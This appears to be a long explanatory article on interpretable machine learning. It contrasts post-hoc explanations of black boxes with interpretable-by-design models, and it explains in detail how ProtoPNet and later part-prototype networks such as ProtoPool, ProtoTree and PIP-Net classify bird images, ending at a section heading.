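# Can accurate models be interpretable by design? Prototype networks and separable tree ensembles

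## What does it mean for a model to be interpretable from the start?

Machine learning fits a model to past examples and then uses it to make predictions about new cases, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, whether a scan shows a tumour, or which species of bird appears in a photograph. Many of these models are black boxes, which means that people cannot follow their computation because it is too complex or kept secret. Some researchers use a separate method after training to explain a model's predictions (post-hoc explanation). Others make the model interpretable by design, restricting its form before training so that people can follow the computation itself.

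Criminal justice offers an example of each. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial score, in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica approximated the scores with a linear model, a weighted sum of a person's characteristics. The model gave weight to race even when it included age and criminal history, and the journalists concluded that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, disputes the inference. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and race is correlated with age and criminal record in the data, so a linear approximation can put weight on race even if COMPAS never uses it.

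Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, compares COMPAS with a model that the CORELS algorithm learned from data on Broward County, Florida. The whole model is three rules, checked in order. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. For a 22-year-old man with two prior offences, the complete reason for the prediction is that the second rule applies. A linear approximation of his COMPAS score would give weights for his age, record and race, but nobody outside the company could check that the score uses them in that way. The two models have similar error rates on the Broward County data.

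An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. The rule list is its own explanation, so it is automatically faithful. That does not make it fair or wise. It predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no record, but anyone who reads it can see this and object. COMPAS is a black box only because the company keeps its formula secret, and its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if it were published. Complexity is a harder obstacle than secrecy, because publishing a model with millions of parameters does not make it understandable.

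### Three senses of the word

"Interpretable" has no agreed definition. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separated three senses that researchers still use. The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person can work through every step from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time, as with the three-rule list. Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning a person can grasp, even if the whole model is too large to hold in mind. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For instance, fitting a linear model provably converges on a unique solution, but there is no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the senses as nested,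 so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent.

A model's size affects its interpretability as much as its type does. Lipton notes that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Readable parts can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone can therefore read that weight correctly and understand what the model computes without learning how vaccination affects flu risk.

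Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* and sorted them by Lipton's senses. They put decision trees under simulatability, nearest-neighbour methods under algorithmic transparency, and linear models and explainable boosting machines under decomposability. Explainable boosting machines are tree ensembles that split into separate curves for single features. Part-prototype networks, which classify an image by comparing its parts with stored examples, are also meant to be decomposable, but only in their last steps, and the network that feeds those steps is as opaque as any other.

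*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines interpretability relative to a user. Under this definition, a function is interpretable to a user if the user, given the same inputs translated into familiar terms, would reach the same result by their own reasoning. Interpretability is therefore a matter of degree and varies between users. Nobody could verify it by checking every possible input, because even 100 black-or-white pixels can form 2<sup>100</sup> different images, about 10<sup>30</sup>. Verification becomes feasible only if the model first compresses its input into a small set of quantities that the user can name.

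### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin first argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong," since an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be the same function and would make the black box unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model in some cases. If the two agree in 90% of cases, a defendant cannot know whether their own case is in the other 10%, and so cannot trust the explanation, or trust the model because of it.

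Even an explanation that matches all of a model's outputs may not show how the model reaches them, because two functions can produce the same outputs from different features, as the dispute over COMPAS illustrates. A correct explanation may also omit what the reader needs. Saliency maps, a common post-hoc method for images, highlight the pixels that most influence a network's output. Rudin prints two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, and the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

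A judge has to combine a risk score with facts the score leaves out, but some judges may not know that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Complicated inputs also invite mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of 130 entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. Rudin sees little gain in accuracy from black boxes to offset these problems when the data have meaningful columns. In her work on New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but reading the models exposed faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions significantly. She concludes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs as well. She suggests making this a legal mandate, or at least requiring those who introduce black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives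 are.

The logical step rules out only a simpler function that matches the model everywhere. A statement about one prediction, such as "With $1,000 less debt you would have got the loan," can still be exactly true of a black box. Rudin's separate objection to such counterfactual explanations is that several changes might reverse the decision, and the lender does not know which would be easiest for the applicant.

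Researchers can measure how far approximations fall short of the black box. SHAP, a popular post-hoc method, takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. LIME, another, fits a small linear model to the black box's outputs near one case. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned each method's output into one curve per feature, added up the curves, and compared the total with the black box's output on unseen data. Across 13 real datasets, the SHAP curves reproduced about 80% of the variance in that output and the LIME curves 54%. Much of what SHAP misses is interaction between features, which no sum of single-feature curves can represent. Most of the gap between LIME and SHAP comes from the scale of LIME's curves, and rescaling them raises LIME's figure to 76%. Still, an analyst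 who reads the curves and adds them up, as would be natural, gets a total that differs noticeably from the model's output.

Philosophers have nonetheless defended post-hoc explanations. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that these explanations are approximations but deny that this makes them useless. Human experts often explain their judgments in ways that don't match how they reached them, and people rely on those explanations anyway. Their best evidence is an experiment by Senoner and colleagues on chest X-rays, where radiologists working with an AI system and its saliency maps identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately than with the black box alone. The maps helped the radiologists follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. But in other experiments that Hatherley and colleagues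 cite, explanations sometimes increased people's uncritical reliance on the machine, and one method generated reassuring pictures for untrained networks. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that explanations of single predictions can reveal patterns that a global account misses.

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, question whether users need to understand the model. They argue that astronomers can establish that an opaque method is reliable, provided that independent methods check its results. This condition is hard to meet outside astronomy. For example, a court that detains someone never learns whether that person would have been arrested if released.

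None of these defences gives a reason to prefer a black box over an equally accurate interpretable model. They matter where no such model exists, so their importance depends largely on how often that happens.

### The claimed trade-off

*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) is the classic statement of the view that accuracy and interpretability conflict. Breiman, a Berkeley statistician, had helped invent the modern decision tree. A tree is a series of questions about a case (is the patient over 60? is the blood pressure above 150?). Each answer determines the next question, and the last answer determines the prediction. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

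An ensemble combines the predictions of many models. In a random forest, Breiman's own method, each tree is built with some randomness and the trees then vote. The error fell from 12.4% for a single tree to 3.4% for a forest in letter recognition, and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes data. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, because nobody can trace a vote among a hundred trees. He called this conflict between accuracy and interpretability the Occam dilemma, and advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand the result afterwards, which is more or less what post-hoc explanation does.

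Boosting builds its ensemble in sequence. The first tree makes rough predictions, the second learns to correct the errors of the first, the third corrects what the first two still get wrong, and the model's output is the sum:

f(x) = T<sub>1</sub>(x) + T<sub>2</sub>(x) + … + T<sub>M</sub>(x)

Here x is the case, T<sub>m</sub> is the m-th tree (usually scaled down so that no single tree dominates), and M is the number of trees, often in the hundreds. Software such as XGBoost has made gradient-boosted trees a standard choice for tabular data. A person can read each tree but usually can't interpret their sum.

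In a comment on Breiman's paper, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, reported that his company's interpretable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman replied that this was an exception. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, agrees with Hoadley and thinks Breiman's idea of a simple model was too narrow. It covered linear models and trees grown by a 1984 procedure that never optimises the tree as a whole. Today's optimised trees and additive models (sums of one curve per feature) predict better and still fit on a sheet of paper. But Rudin limits the claim in this paper to problems with noisy outcomes, such as predicting who will commit a crime, where many different models do about equally well, and grants that complex neural networks dominate vision and language.

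Recent studies on tabular data tend to find that interpretable models perform worse than black boxes, usually by a modest amount. Selbæk and Hammer compared an additive model with black boxes by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The additive model averaged 0.900 and the black boxes 0.917. The black-box figure is an average over four types of model, so the gap between the additive model and the best black box on each dataset is probably wider. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, readable rules settled 93.5% of cases, at an average decision cost 9.1% above XGBoost's. Among 2,738 kidneys of low estimated risk that had gone to waste, the readable system recommended 1,920 for placement outside the usual order and XGBoost 2,079. That difference of 159 kidneys is hard to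 dismiss, and it lends some support to Lipton's warning that winning doctors' trust with transparent models might conflict with the longer-term aim of better care.

*Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability contentious. *Transparent AI* (2025) takes the middle position that the gap is small on simple or well-understood problems and may grow with high-dimensional data. The trade-off looks doubtful as a general law, given cases like Hoadley's, but there is fair support for the claim that it often occurs.

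### Why images are harder than tables

A table column such as "number of prior offences" refers to the same thing in every row, so a reader can make sense of a rule or a curve about it, but only if they understand the column. Rossberg and colleagues give the example of a loan refused because the applicant's "character" was too low. They used a survey to score how well people understood each column in two datasets. Models that used only the five best-understood of the ten most predictive columns were still accurate.

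A pixel has no fixed meaning, unlike a column in a table. The pixel in row 80, column 112 may show sky in one photograph and a wing feather in the next, so a short list of important pixels would not explain a model's predictions the way a short list of important table columns can.

Convolutional networks deal with this by building their own features. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds wherever a certain pattern occurs, such as an edge at a given angle. Later layers apply filters to those responses to detect larger patterns. Near the end of the network, the image has become a coarse grid in which each cell holds a vector, often of several hundred numbers, that describes one region of the image. These numbers are latent features, and the space of such vectors is the latent space. The pretrained network that produces the grid is called the backbone.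 The network treats regions with similar vectors as similar, but the individual numbers have no names and need not correspond to anything a person would recognize.

Interpretability by design therefore requires different work for tables and images. The inputs in a table are already meaningful, so the designer has to keep their effects separate in the model. For an image, the designer must first find something meaningful to show. Rudin suggests copying how experts explain a classification to each other, by pointing at parts of the picture and saying what they resemble.

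### Two tests

Claiming that a model is both accurate and interpretable requires evidence for each property. Its accuracy should be comparable to that of the best unconstrained model on the same data. Rudin rightly criticizes people who compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and blame interpretability for the difference. It would be equally unfair to compare a new additive model with an old or badly tuned black box.

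The other test, which researchers run much less often, is whether people understand what the model shows them. Billa and colleagues note that many aspects of interpretability depend on human judgement, and their benchmark of 216 datasets, like others of its size, relies on structural proxies such as the number of nodes in a tree. These proxies cannot detect a curve that experts misread, or a stored example whose resemblance to the new image nobody can see. Finding those failures takes an experiment in which people see what the model shows and then try to predict its output on new cases.

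## How does a prototype network classify an image?

Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the first part-prototype network, ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network), in *This Looks Like That* (2018; final version published in 2019).

ProtoPNet's main test was CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. The network normally stores ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in all. Each prototype is a vector that represents a small part of one training photograph, such as the head of a particular woodpecker.

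### From pixels to similarity scores

ProtoPNet takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as input. Its backbone consists of the convolutional layers of a standard image classifier, such as VGG-16, already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. Chen and colleagues add two small layers at the end. The output is a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. If the cells divided the photograph evenly, each would describe a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

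A prototype is a vector of the same length, so the network can compare it directly with any cell. It takes the difference between the two vectors at each position, squares these differences and adds them up:

d² = (z<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)² + (z<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)² + … + (z<sub>D</sub> − p<sub>D</sub>)²

Here z is the cell's vector, p is the prototype and D is the number of entries in each. The result, d², is the squared distance between them in the latent space. The network then turns the distance into a score that is high when the vectors are close:

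similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small positive constant that keeps the score finite when the two vectors are identical. If ε is 0.0001 and d² is 0.01, the fraction is 1.01 divided by 0.0101, which is 100, and the similarity is about 4.6. If d² is 1, the fraction is almost exactly 2 and the similarity is about 0.69. A perfect match would score 9.2, while a d² of 10 would score only 0.1. The score therefore differs widely between good and very good matches but is close to zero for all poor ones.

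The network compares each prototype with all 49 positions in the grid and keeps only the highest score. A woodpecker's head therefore counts the same in the top left corner as in the centre, and a second, slightly worse match elsewhere adds nothing. With 2,000 prototypes, the network makes 98,000 comparisons and keeps 2,000 scores, one per prototype. These scores are the only information about the photograph that the last layer receives.

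### Adding up the points

The last layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. For species k the total is

total<sub>k</sub> = w<sub>k,1</sub>s<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>k,2</sub>s<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>k,2000</sub>s<sub>2000</sub>

where s<sub>j</sub> is the best similarity score for prototype j and w<sub>k,j</sub> is the weight between that prototype and species k. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

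Chen and colleagues follow a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker through this calculation. The bird's head scores 6.499 against a prototype of a red-bellied woodpecker's head, and its wing scores 4.392 against a wing prototype of the same species. They print the three strongest rows for this species and three rows for a similar one, the red-cockaded woodpecker:

| Species | Similarity | Weight | Points |
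|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied (head) | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied (wing) | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied (third prototype) | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| **Red-bellied, total of all rows** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| **Red-cockaded, total of all rows** | | | **16.886** |

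Chen and colleagues compare this to a scoring sheet, which anyone can check with a calculator. The sheet also helps a person find the comparison that caused a misclassification. In one of their examples, a Wilson's warbler gets 15.979 points for its own species and 18.698 for the prothonotary warbler. The rows show that the bird's head matched a prothonotary warbler's head better than it matched the Wilson's warbler heads.

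The printed rows are only an extract, however. The three red-bellied rows add up to 16.929 points, just over half of that species' total. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented example to show how seeing only the top rows can mislead a reader. Its small network has two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin, and five prototypes. In one image, the royal penguin's beak is by far the best match, with a score of 8, and the network chooses royal penguin by 115 points to 47. When the scores of two emperor prototypes are raised from 1 and 3 to 6 and 7, the royal beak is still the best match, but the network chooses emperor penguin by 137 to 115. Knowing that the royal beak is the best match is therefore not enough to tell which class the network will choose.

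Soria and colleagues also calculated how many of the highest scores a reader would need to be certain of the prediction, whatever the remaining scores were. For a ProtoPNet trained on CUB, the average was 239 prototypes, with 217 for correct predictions and 352 for wrong ones. A follow-up, *Beyond L<sub>2</sub>* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026), reports an average of 314 for a newly trained ProtoPNet, with wide variation between images. Certainty is a demanding standard because it covers combinations of scores that real photographs may never produce, and a much shorter list might be a good guide in practice. But a reader who sees only the top three scores, or even the top ten, can't tell whether the others would have changed the prediction.

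### Training in three stages

CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species, so Chen and colleagues made rotated, skewed, distorted and mirrored copies until each species had about 1,200. The only labels are the species names. Nobody marks the heads or wings, so the network has to learn which parts are worth storing.

The first stage adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the numbers a little in whatever direction lowers a cost. Meanwhile the last layer stays fixed, with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. The cost has three parts:

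cost = classification error + λ<sub>1</sub> × cluster cost + λ<sub>2</sub> × separation cost

The constants λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> set the relative importance of the terms. The cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any cell of a training image and any prototype of the correct species, averaged over all training images. Lowering it makes at least one part of each cardinal photograph closely resemble a cardinal prototype. The separation cost is the same average computed with the prototypes of all the wrong species, with a minus sign in front. Lowering it pushes every part of the cardinal away from the prototypes of other species.

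Like the separation cost, the fixed weight of −0.5 discourages prototypes that match other species. If part of a cardinal closely matches a tanager prototype, the match lowers the image's cardinal score and increases the classification error. A prototype of something common to many species, such as an ordinary black eye, would often increase the error in this way, so training favours features that are typical of one species and rare in the others.

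At the end of this stage a prototype is still just a list of numbers that need not correspond to any picture. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from any training photograph of the same species. In symbols, the new prototype is

p′ = the z in Z that minimises ‖z − p‖²

where Z is the set of all cell vectors from that species' training photographs and ‖z − p‖ is the distance between z and p. Afterwards every prototype is identical to the vector of one cell in one real photograph. To display it, the software enlarges that photograph's 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of pixels. The same enlargement produces the heat maps for new photographs.

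Two prototypes sometimes land on the same cell. For example, the network trained in 2018 has two identical prototypes for the common tern, each with a weight of 1.323. Together they act as one prototype with a weight of 2.646, so a network can have fewer distinct prototypes than its designer chose.

In the third stage, the backbone and prototypes stay fixed and only the last layer changes. Training now minimises the classification error plus a penalty proportional to the absolute size of every weight between a prototype and another species. This problem is convex, so the optimisation can't get stuck in an inferior local solution. The penalty moves the weights of −0.5 towards zero, because Chen and colleagues want to avoid explanations by elimination, such as "this is a cardinal because it doesn't look like a tanager". The weights between a prototype and its own species can change too, which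 is how the woodpecker's head prototype ended up with a weight of 1.180 instead of 1.

The other weights become small but not zero. Soria and colleagues (2026) describe ProtoPNet's last layer as dense because every prototype still has a slight influence on every class. For each species, 1,990 prototypes belong to other species, so even slight influences can add up to an effect that no short extract of the sheet would show.

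### How much damage can projection do?

Projection overwrites vectors that the first stage tuned for accuracy, so it could in principle change many predictions. But Chen and colleagues prove, roughly, that an image's classification stays the same if the network classified it correctly by a wide margin and projection moves the prototypes only slightly.

To state it exactly, take one correctly classified image. Let p be a prototype before projection, p′ the same prototype afterwards, and z the cell vector in the image that is nearest to p. The theorem assumes the following:

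- The cell that is nearest to p is also the nearest to p′.
- For some number δ between 0 and 1, every prototype moves only a short way compared with its distance from z. For the correct class, ‖p′ − p‖ ≤ (√(1 + δ) − 1)‖z − p‖ and also ‖z − p‖ ≤ √(1 − δ). For the other classes, ‖p′ − p‖ ≤ θ‖z − p‖ − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1 + δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2 − δ).
- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m.
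- The weight between a prototype and its own class is 1, and all other weights are 0.

Under these assumptions, projection lowers the total of the correct class by at most

Δ = m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and raises the total of any other class by at most Δ. If the correct class was ahead by 2Δ or more, it therefore stays ahead.

For the correct class, the triangle inequality implies that the distance from z to the prototype can grow by a factor of at most √(1 + δ), so d² can grow by a factor of at most 1 + δ. This growth increases the denominator of the similarity formula, which lowers the score by at most log(1 + δ). The numerator, d² + 1, starts at no more than 2 − δ and cannot fall below 1, so a decrease in the numerator lowers the score by at most log(2 − δ). Adding the two bounds and multiplying by m, the number of prototypes in the class, gives Δ.

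The bound is loose. The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is always greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per class the required lead is at least 13.9 points, however little the prototypes move. The requirement peaks at 16.2 points, when δ is 0.5. The red-bellied woodpecker led the red-cockaded by 15.85, about the lead required, but that figure comes from the finished network with its final weights. Another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a common tern, had almost equal totals for common tern and black tern, and the theorem does not cover photographs with so small a lead.

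Some of the assumptions are also hard to meet. When δ is 0.25, a prototype of the correct class may move by only about 12% of its distance from the image's nearest cell, so a closer match leaves less room for movement. Chen and colleagues rely on the cluster cost to keep these movements small. But that cost only measures how far each image is from the nearest prototype of its species, so a prototype that isn't the nearest for any image could be far from every training patch without raising the cost. The theorem also assumes weights of 1 and 0, but the network's weights are 1 and −0.5 at the time of projection. The theorem makes it plausible that projection is mostly harmless, but each network's accuracy still has to be measured after projection.

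### From whole digits to parts of birds

Projection solved a problem with an earlier design from Chen and colleagues' group. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) had already introduced a network that classifies images by their distance to learned prototypes, but each of its prototypes represents a whole image. The network contains an autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short vector, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the image from that vector. In the paper's main experiment, on handwritten digits, the encoder reduces 784 pixels to 40 numbers. The network stores 15 prototypes, each also a list of 40 numbers, and a person can see what a prototype looks like by running it through the decoder.

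The loss function has four terms: the classification error, the error of the reconstructed images, a term that pulls every prototype towards some training image, and a term that pulls every training image towards some prototype. Li and colleagues tested the last two on a network that recognises the angle of a car. When they removed the pull on the prototypes, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like cars. Removing the pull on the training images made some prototypes near copies of one another. ProtoPNet's cluster cost derives from the pull on the training images, but applies within each class and to parts of images. Projection replaces the pull on the prototypes with a stricter requirement, that each prototype be identical to a training example.

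Another difference is that the earlier network applies its weights directly to the distances, without first converting them into similarities, and the important weights are negative. The prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for the class 0, so an image far from that prototype gets a much lower score for that class. The correct digit scores highest because the other digits' scores are reduced more. This is close to the reasoning by elimination that ProtoPNet's third training stage discourages.

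Prototypes in the earlier network don't belong to a particular class, which can make them confusing. One of them looks like a 2 when decoded, but its weights for 7 and 8 (−4.82 and −4.14) are stronger than its weight for 2 (−2.69). Li and colleagues point out that the shape resembles a 7 with its tail hidden and an 8 with its ends joined. That explanation is reasonable, but a person who saw only the picture would have expected its strongest weight to be for 2. ProtoPNet avoids this by assigning each prototype to a class from the start.

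The earlier network was almost as accurate on digits as an ordinary convolutional network of similar size, classifying 99.22% of the test images correctly compared with 99.23%. On the car angles the figures were 93.5% and 94.2%. But when Chen and colleagues trained it on datasets of natural photographs such as CUB, the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures, so people could not recognise the prototypes or use them to understand a classification. ProtoPNet has no decoder and instead shows each prototype as a piece of an actual photograph. Each prototype is the size of one cell rather than the whole grid, so the network can compare a bird's head with one example and its wing with another.

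### What a reader can check

*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of part-prototype networks, lists three reasons why researchers regard ProtoPNet as interpretable. Its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the architecture. Given the 2,000 similarity scores and the weights, a person can reproduce every total exactly, without the approximation that LIME or SHAP makes. But with so many scores, this part of the network is hardly simulatable in Lipton's sense.

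Whether the prototypes are meaningful depends on the backbone, which produces the vectors that the rest of the network compares. A score of 6.499 means that two of these vectors are close together, but a reader can't tell from it whether the red on the head, the texture of the feathers or the outline of the beak made them close. Elhadri and colleagues count this among the main obstacles to interpreting such networks. Li and colleagues acknowledged the same limitation in their own design, which they said allows people only to "partially trace the path of classification". *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) calls networks of this type "gray-box models".

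The rectangle around a matching part may not mark the pixels that produced the match. Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Keep the Faith* that in the usual backbones each cell of the final grid can depend on the whole photograph, because every layer combines information from neighbouring positions. Making a heat map by enlarging the grid and laying it over the photograph assumes that each cell describes the area it covers. They give a counterexample with two convolutional layers. Each layer's filter copies the value diagonally above and to the left, and the second layer moves two pixels at a time. If only the top left pixel of a 3 by 3 image is bright, only the bottom right cell of the 2 by 2 output is active, so the heat map would highlight the corner opposite the bright pixel.

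Wolf and colleagues built this network to make their point, so it shows that the rectangles can be wrong, but not how often they are wrong in trained networks. To fix the problem, they estimate how much each pixel contributes to the distance between the image and the prototype using Shapley values, the method of dividing credit on which SHAP is based. The resulting map is better founded, but it is a separate approximation applied to a trained backbone, so it reintroduces post-hoc explanation for the part of ProtoPNet that its design leaves opaque.

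None of the three training losses encourages the backbone to measure similarity as a person would. They depend only on the species labels, so the network can place two patches close together for any reason that helps to tell species apart. Chen and colleagues found prototypes that represented green background instead of any part of a bird. These prototypes helped somewhat, since a bird in front of leaves is less likely to be a seabird, but they also caused mistakes among the many woodland species. Chen and colleagues prune such prototypes, which can often be detected automatically because their nearest training patches come from a mixture of species. That check doesn't catch a prototype whose nearest patches all come from the right species but resemble it in a way no person would notice.

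## How do later prototype networks differ from the first?

ProtoPNet's successors still compare parts of a new image with stored patterns, but each changes some step to fix a particular defect. These defects include long scoring sheets, rigid patches, the ambiguity of a single example, and multiple prototypes that show the same part, such as a wing. None of the successors makes the backbone interpretable.

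### Too many prototypes

ProtoPNet gives every species its own ten prototypes, even when the species look alike. Henslow's sparrow and Lincoln's sparrow, for example, may each have a prototype for an almost identical eye. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, merge such prototypes after training an ordinary ProtoPNet. Distance in the latent space is a poor guide to which ones to merge, because the separation cost pushes the prototypes of different species apart even if they show the same feature. ProtoPShare instead checks whether two prototypes, p and q, respond alike to the training images:

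similarity(p, q) = 1 / Σ<sub>x</sub> (g(x, p) − g(x, q))²

Here g(x, p) is the best score of prototype p anywhere in image x, and the sum covers all training images. For each of the most similar pairs, the method deletes p, lets p's species use q, and adds p's weights to q's. It then retrains the last layer and looks for more pairs. The networks started with 2,000 bird prototypes and ended with 400 to 1,000, depending on the backbone. In one case, eighteen prototypes from seventeen species were merged into one for a belly brighter than the wings.

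ProtoPool learns what to share during training, so it doesn't need a finished ProtoPNet. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, give the 200 bird species a common pool of 202 prototypes. Each species has ten slots, and each slot holds a list of values q<sub>1</sub>, …, q<sub>M</sub>, one for each of the M prototypes in the pool. A function called Gumbel-softmax turns these values into the slot's shares:

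y<sub>i</sub> = exp((q<sub>i</sub> + η<sub>i</sub>) / τ) / Σ<sub>m</sub> exp((q<sub>m</sub> + η<sub>m</sub>) / τ)

The η terms are random noise, and τ is a temperature. At a low temperature the largest value gets nearly all of the share, but gradient descent can still adjust the choice. Each prototype starts with a share of about 0.005, and by the end of training one prototype has a share close to 1. An extra loss term penalizes assigning the same prototype to two slots of the same species. Projection then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from any of the species that use it.

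ProtoPool also changes the similarity score to the best match in the image minus the average match over all positions. For a prototype of a striped wing, the best match was 6.10 and the average 0.52, giving a score of 5.58. A prototype of green leaves that matched the whole background equally well would score close to zero, so training favours small, distinctive features.

Sharing prototypes between classes reduces their number but can make explanations stranger. A patch from a photograph of one species may count as evidence for another. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) warn in *This Looks Like Those* that the explanation can look nonsensical if the network relies on a spurious resemblance.

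ProtoTree replaces the scoring sheet with a decision tree. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2021), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, place one prototype at each branching point. The tree finds the patch z in the image that is closest to the prototype p and sends the image to the right, the side for "present", with probability

P(right) = exp(−‖z − p‖)

and to the left with the remaining probability. A distance of 0.1 gives a 90% probability of going right, and a distance of 0.69 gives 50%. During training every image goes both ways at every branch. Its probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path, and the prediction is the average of the leaves' species distributions, weighted by those probabilities. This makes the whole tree differentiable, so gradient descent can train the backbone and prototypes together using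 only the classification error. A separate update rule sets the distributions in the leaves.

A tree of height nine starts with 511 prototypes. After training, most leaves either identify one species or are nearly uniform over all 200. Nauta and colleagues delete every leaf in which no species has a probability above 1%, along with the branches that lead only to such leaves. This reduces the number of prototypes to about 202. The prototypes are already so close to real training patches that projection changes almost nothing.

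The tree can classify a new photograph by following just its most probable path. This matched the full weighted average's answer for 99.9% of test images. The path had about eight prototypes on average and never more than nine. One path identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. A person can follow eight such tests, so this part of the model comes much closer to simulatability than ProtoPNet's 2,000 scores.

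The tree achieves this partly by reasoning from absence, which ProtoPNet's last training stage discourages. In their ProtoPool paper, Rymarczyk and colleagues object that a tree might call a bird a sparrow because it has no red feathers, long beak or wide wings, which is also true of many other species. Prototypes are also sometimes less clear near the root than near the leaves. Nauta and colleagues think this is because a single patch near the root has to divide the whole dataset in two. One of their trees separates the gray catbird from the black tern by looking for a green leaf, a bias that the tree makes easy to see but doesn't prevent.

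PIP-Net, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), has no separate prototype vectors. Each number in a cell's vector is already the response of one channel of the backbone, and PIP-Net treats every channel as a prototype. With one common backbone this gives 768 prototypes, as *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) notes. At each position, a softmax function turns the responses into positive shares that add up to 1, so the prototypes compete for the patch and training pushes one of them to win. The network keeps each prototype's highest share anywhere in the image, s<sub>k</sub>, and adds up the evidence for class c:

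total<sub>c</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>c,k</sub> s<sub>k</sub>, with every w<sub>c,k</sub> ≥ 0

Training begins without labels. One loss term teaches the network to give corresponding patches in two altered copies of the same photograph the same prototype, and a second stops it from using one prototype for everything. *Birds look like cars* (2025) gives the full training loss, which adds the classification error to these two terms. The aim is to make each prototype stand for one visual concept, because in earlier networks the same prototype could respond to things that people regard as different.

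Training also drives many of the class weights to zero, which removes unneeded prototypes from the scoring sheet, but the sheet can still be long. In *ProtoMask*, Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025) trained PIP-Net on bird photographs with a 2,048-channel backbone. The trained network kept about 1,029 prototypes for cropped images and 575 for uncropped ones.

Since PIP-Net has no negative weights, finding a prototype in an image can never lower a class's score. If an unfamiliar image contains none of the prototypes, all the scores stay near zero and PIP-Net can abstain. This safeguard is incomplete because the softmax compares the prototypes only with one another, so an unfamiliar patch can still get a high value for the closest prototype even when the match is poor.

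PIP-Net also drops projection. People see the training patches that activate a channel most strongly, but Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProtoQuant* that the channel itself need not correspond to any real patch.

### Patches that cannot bend

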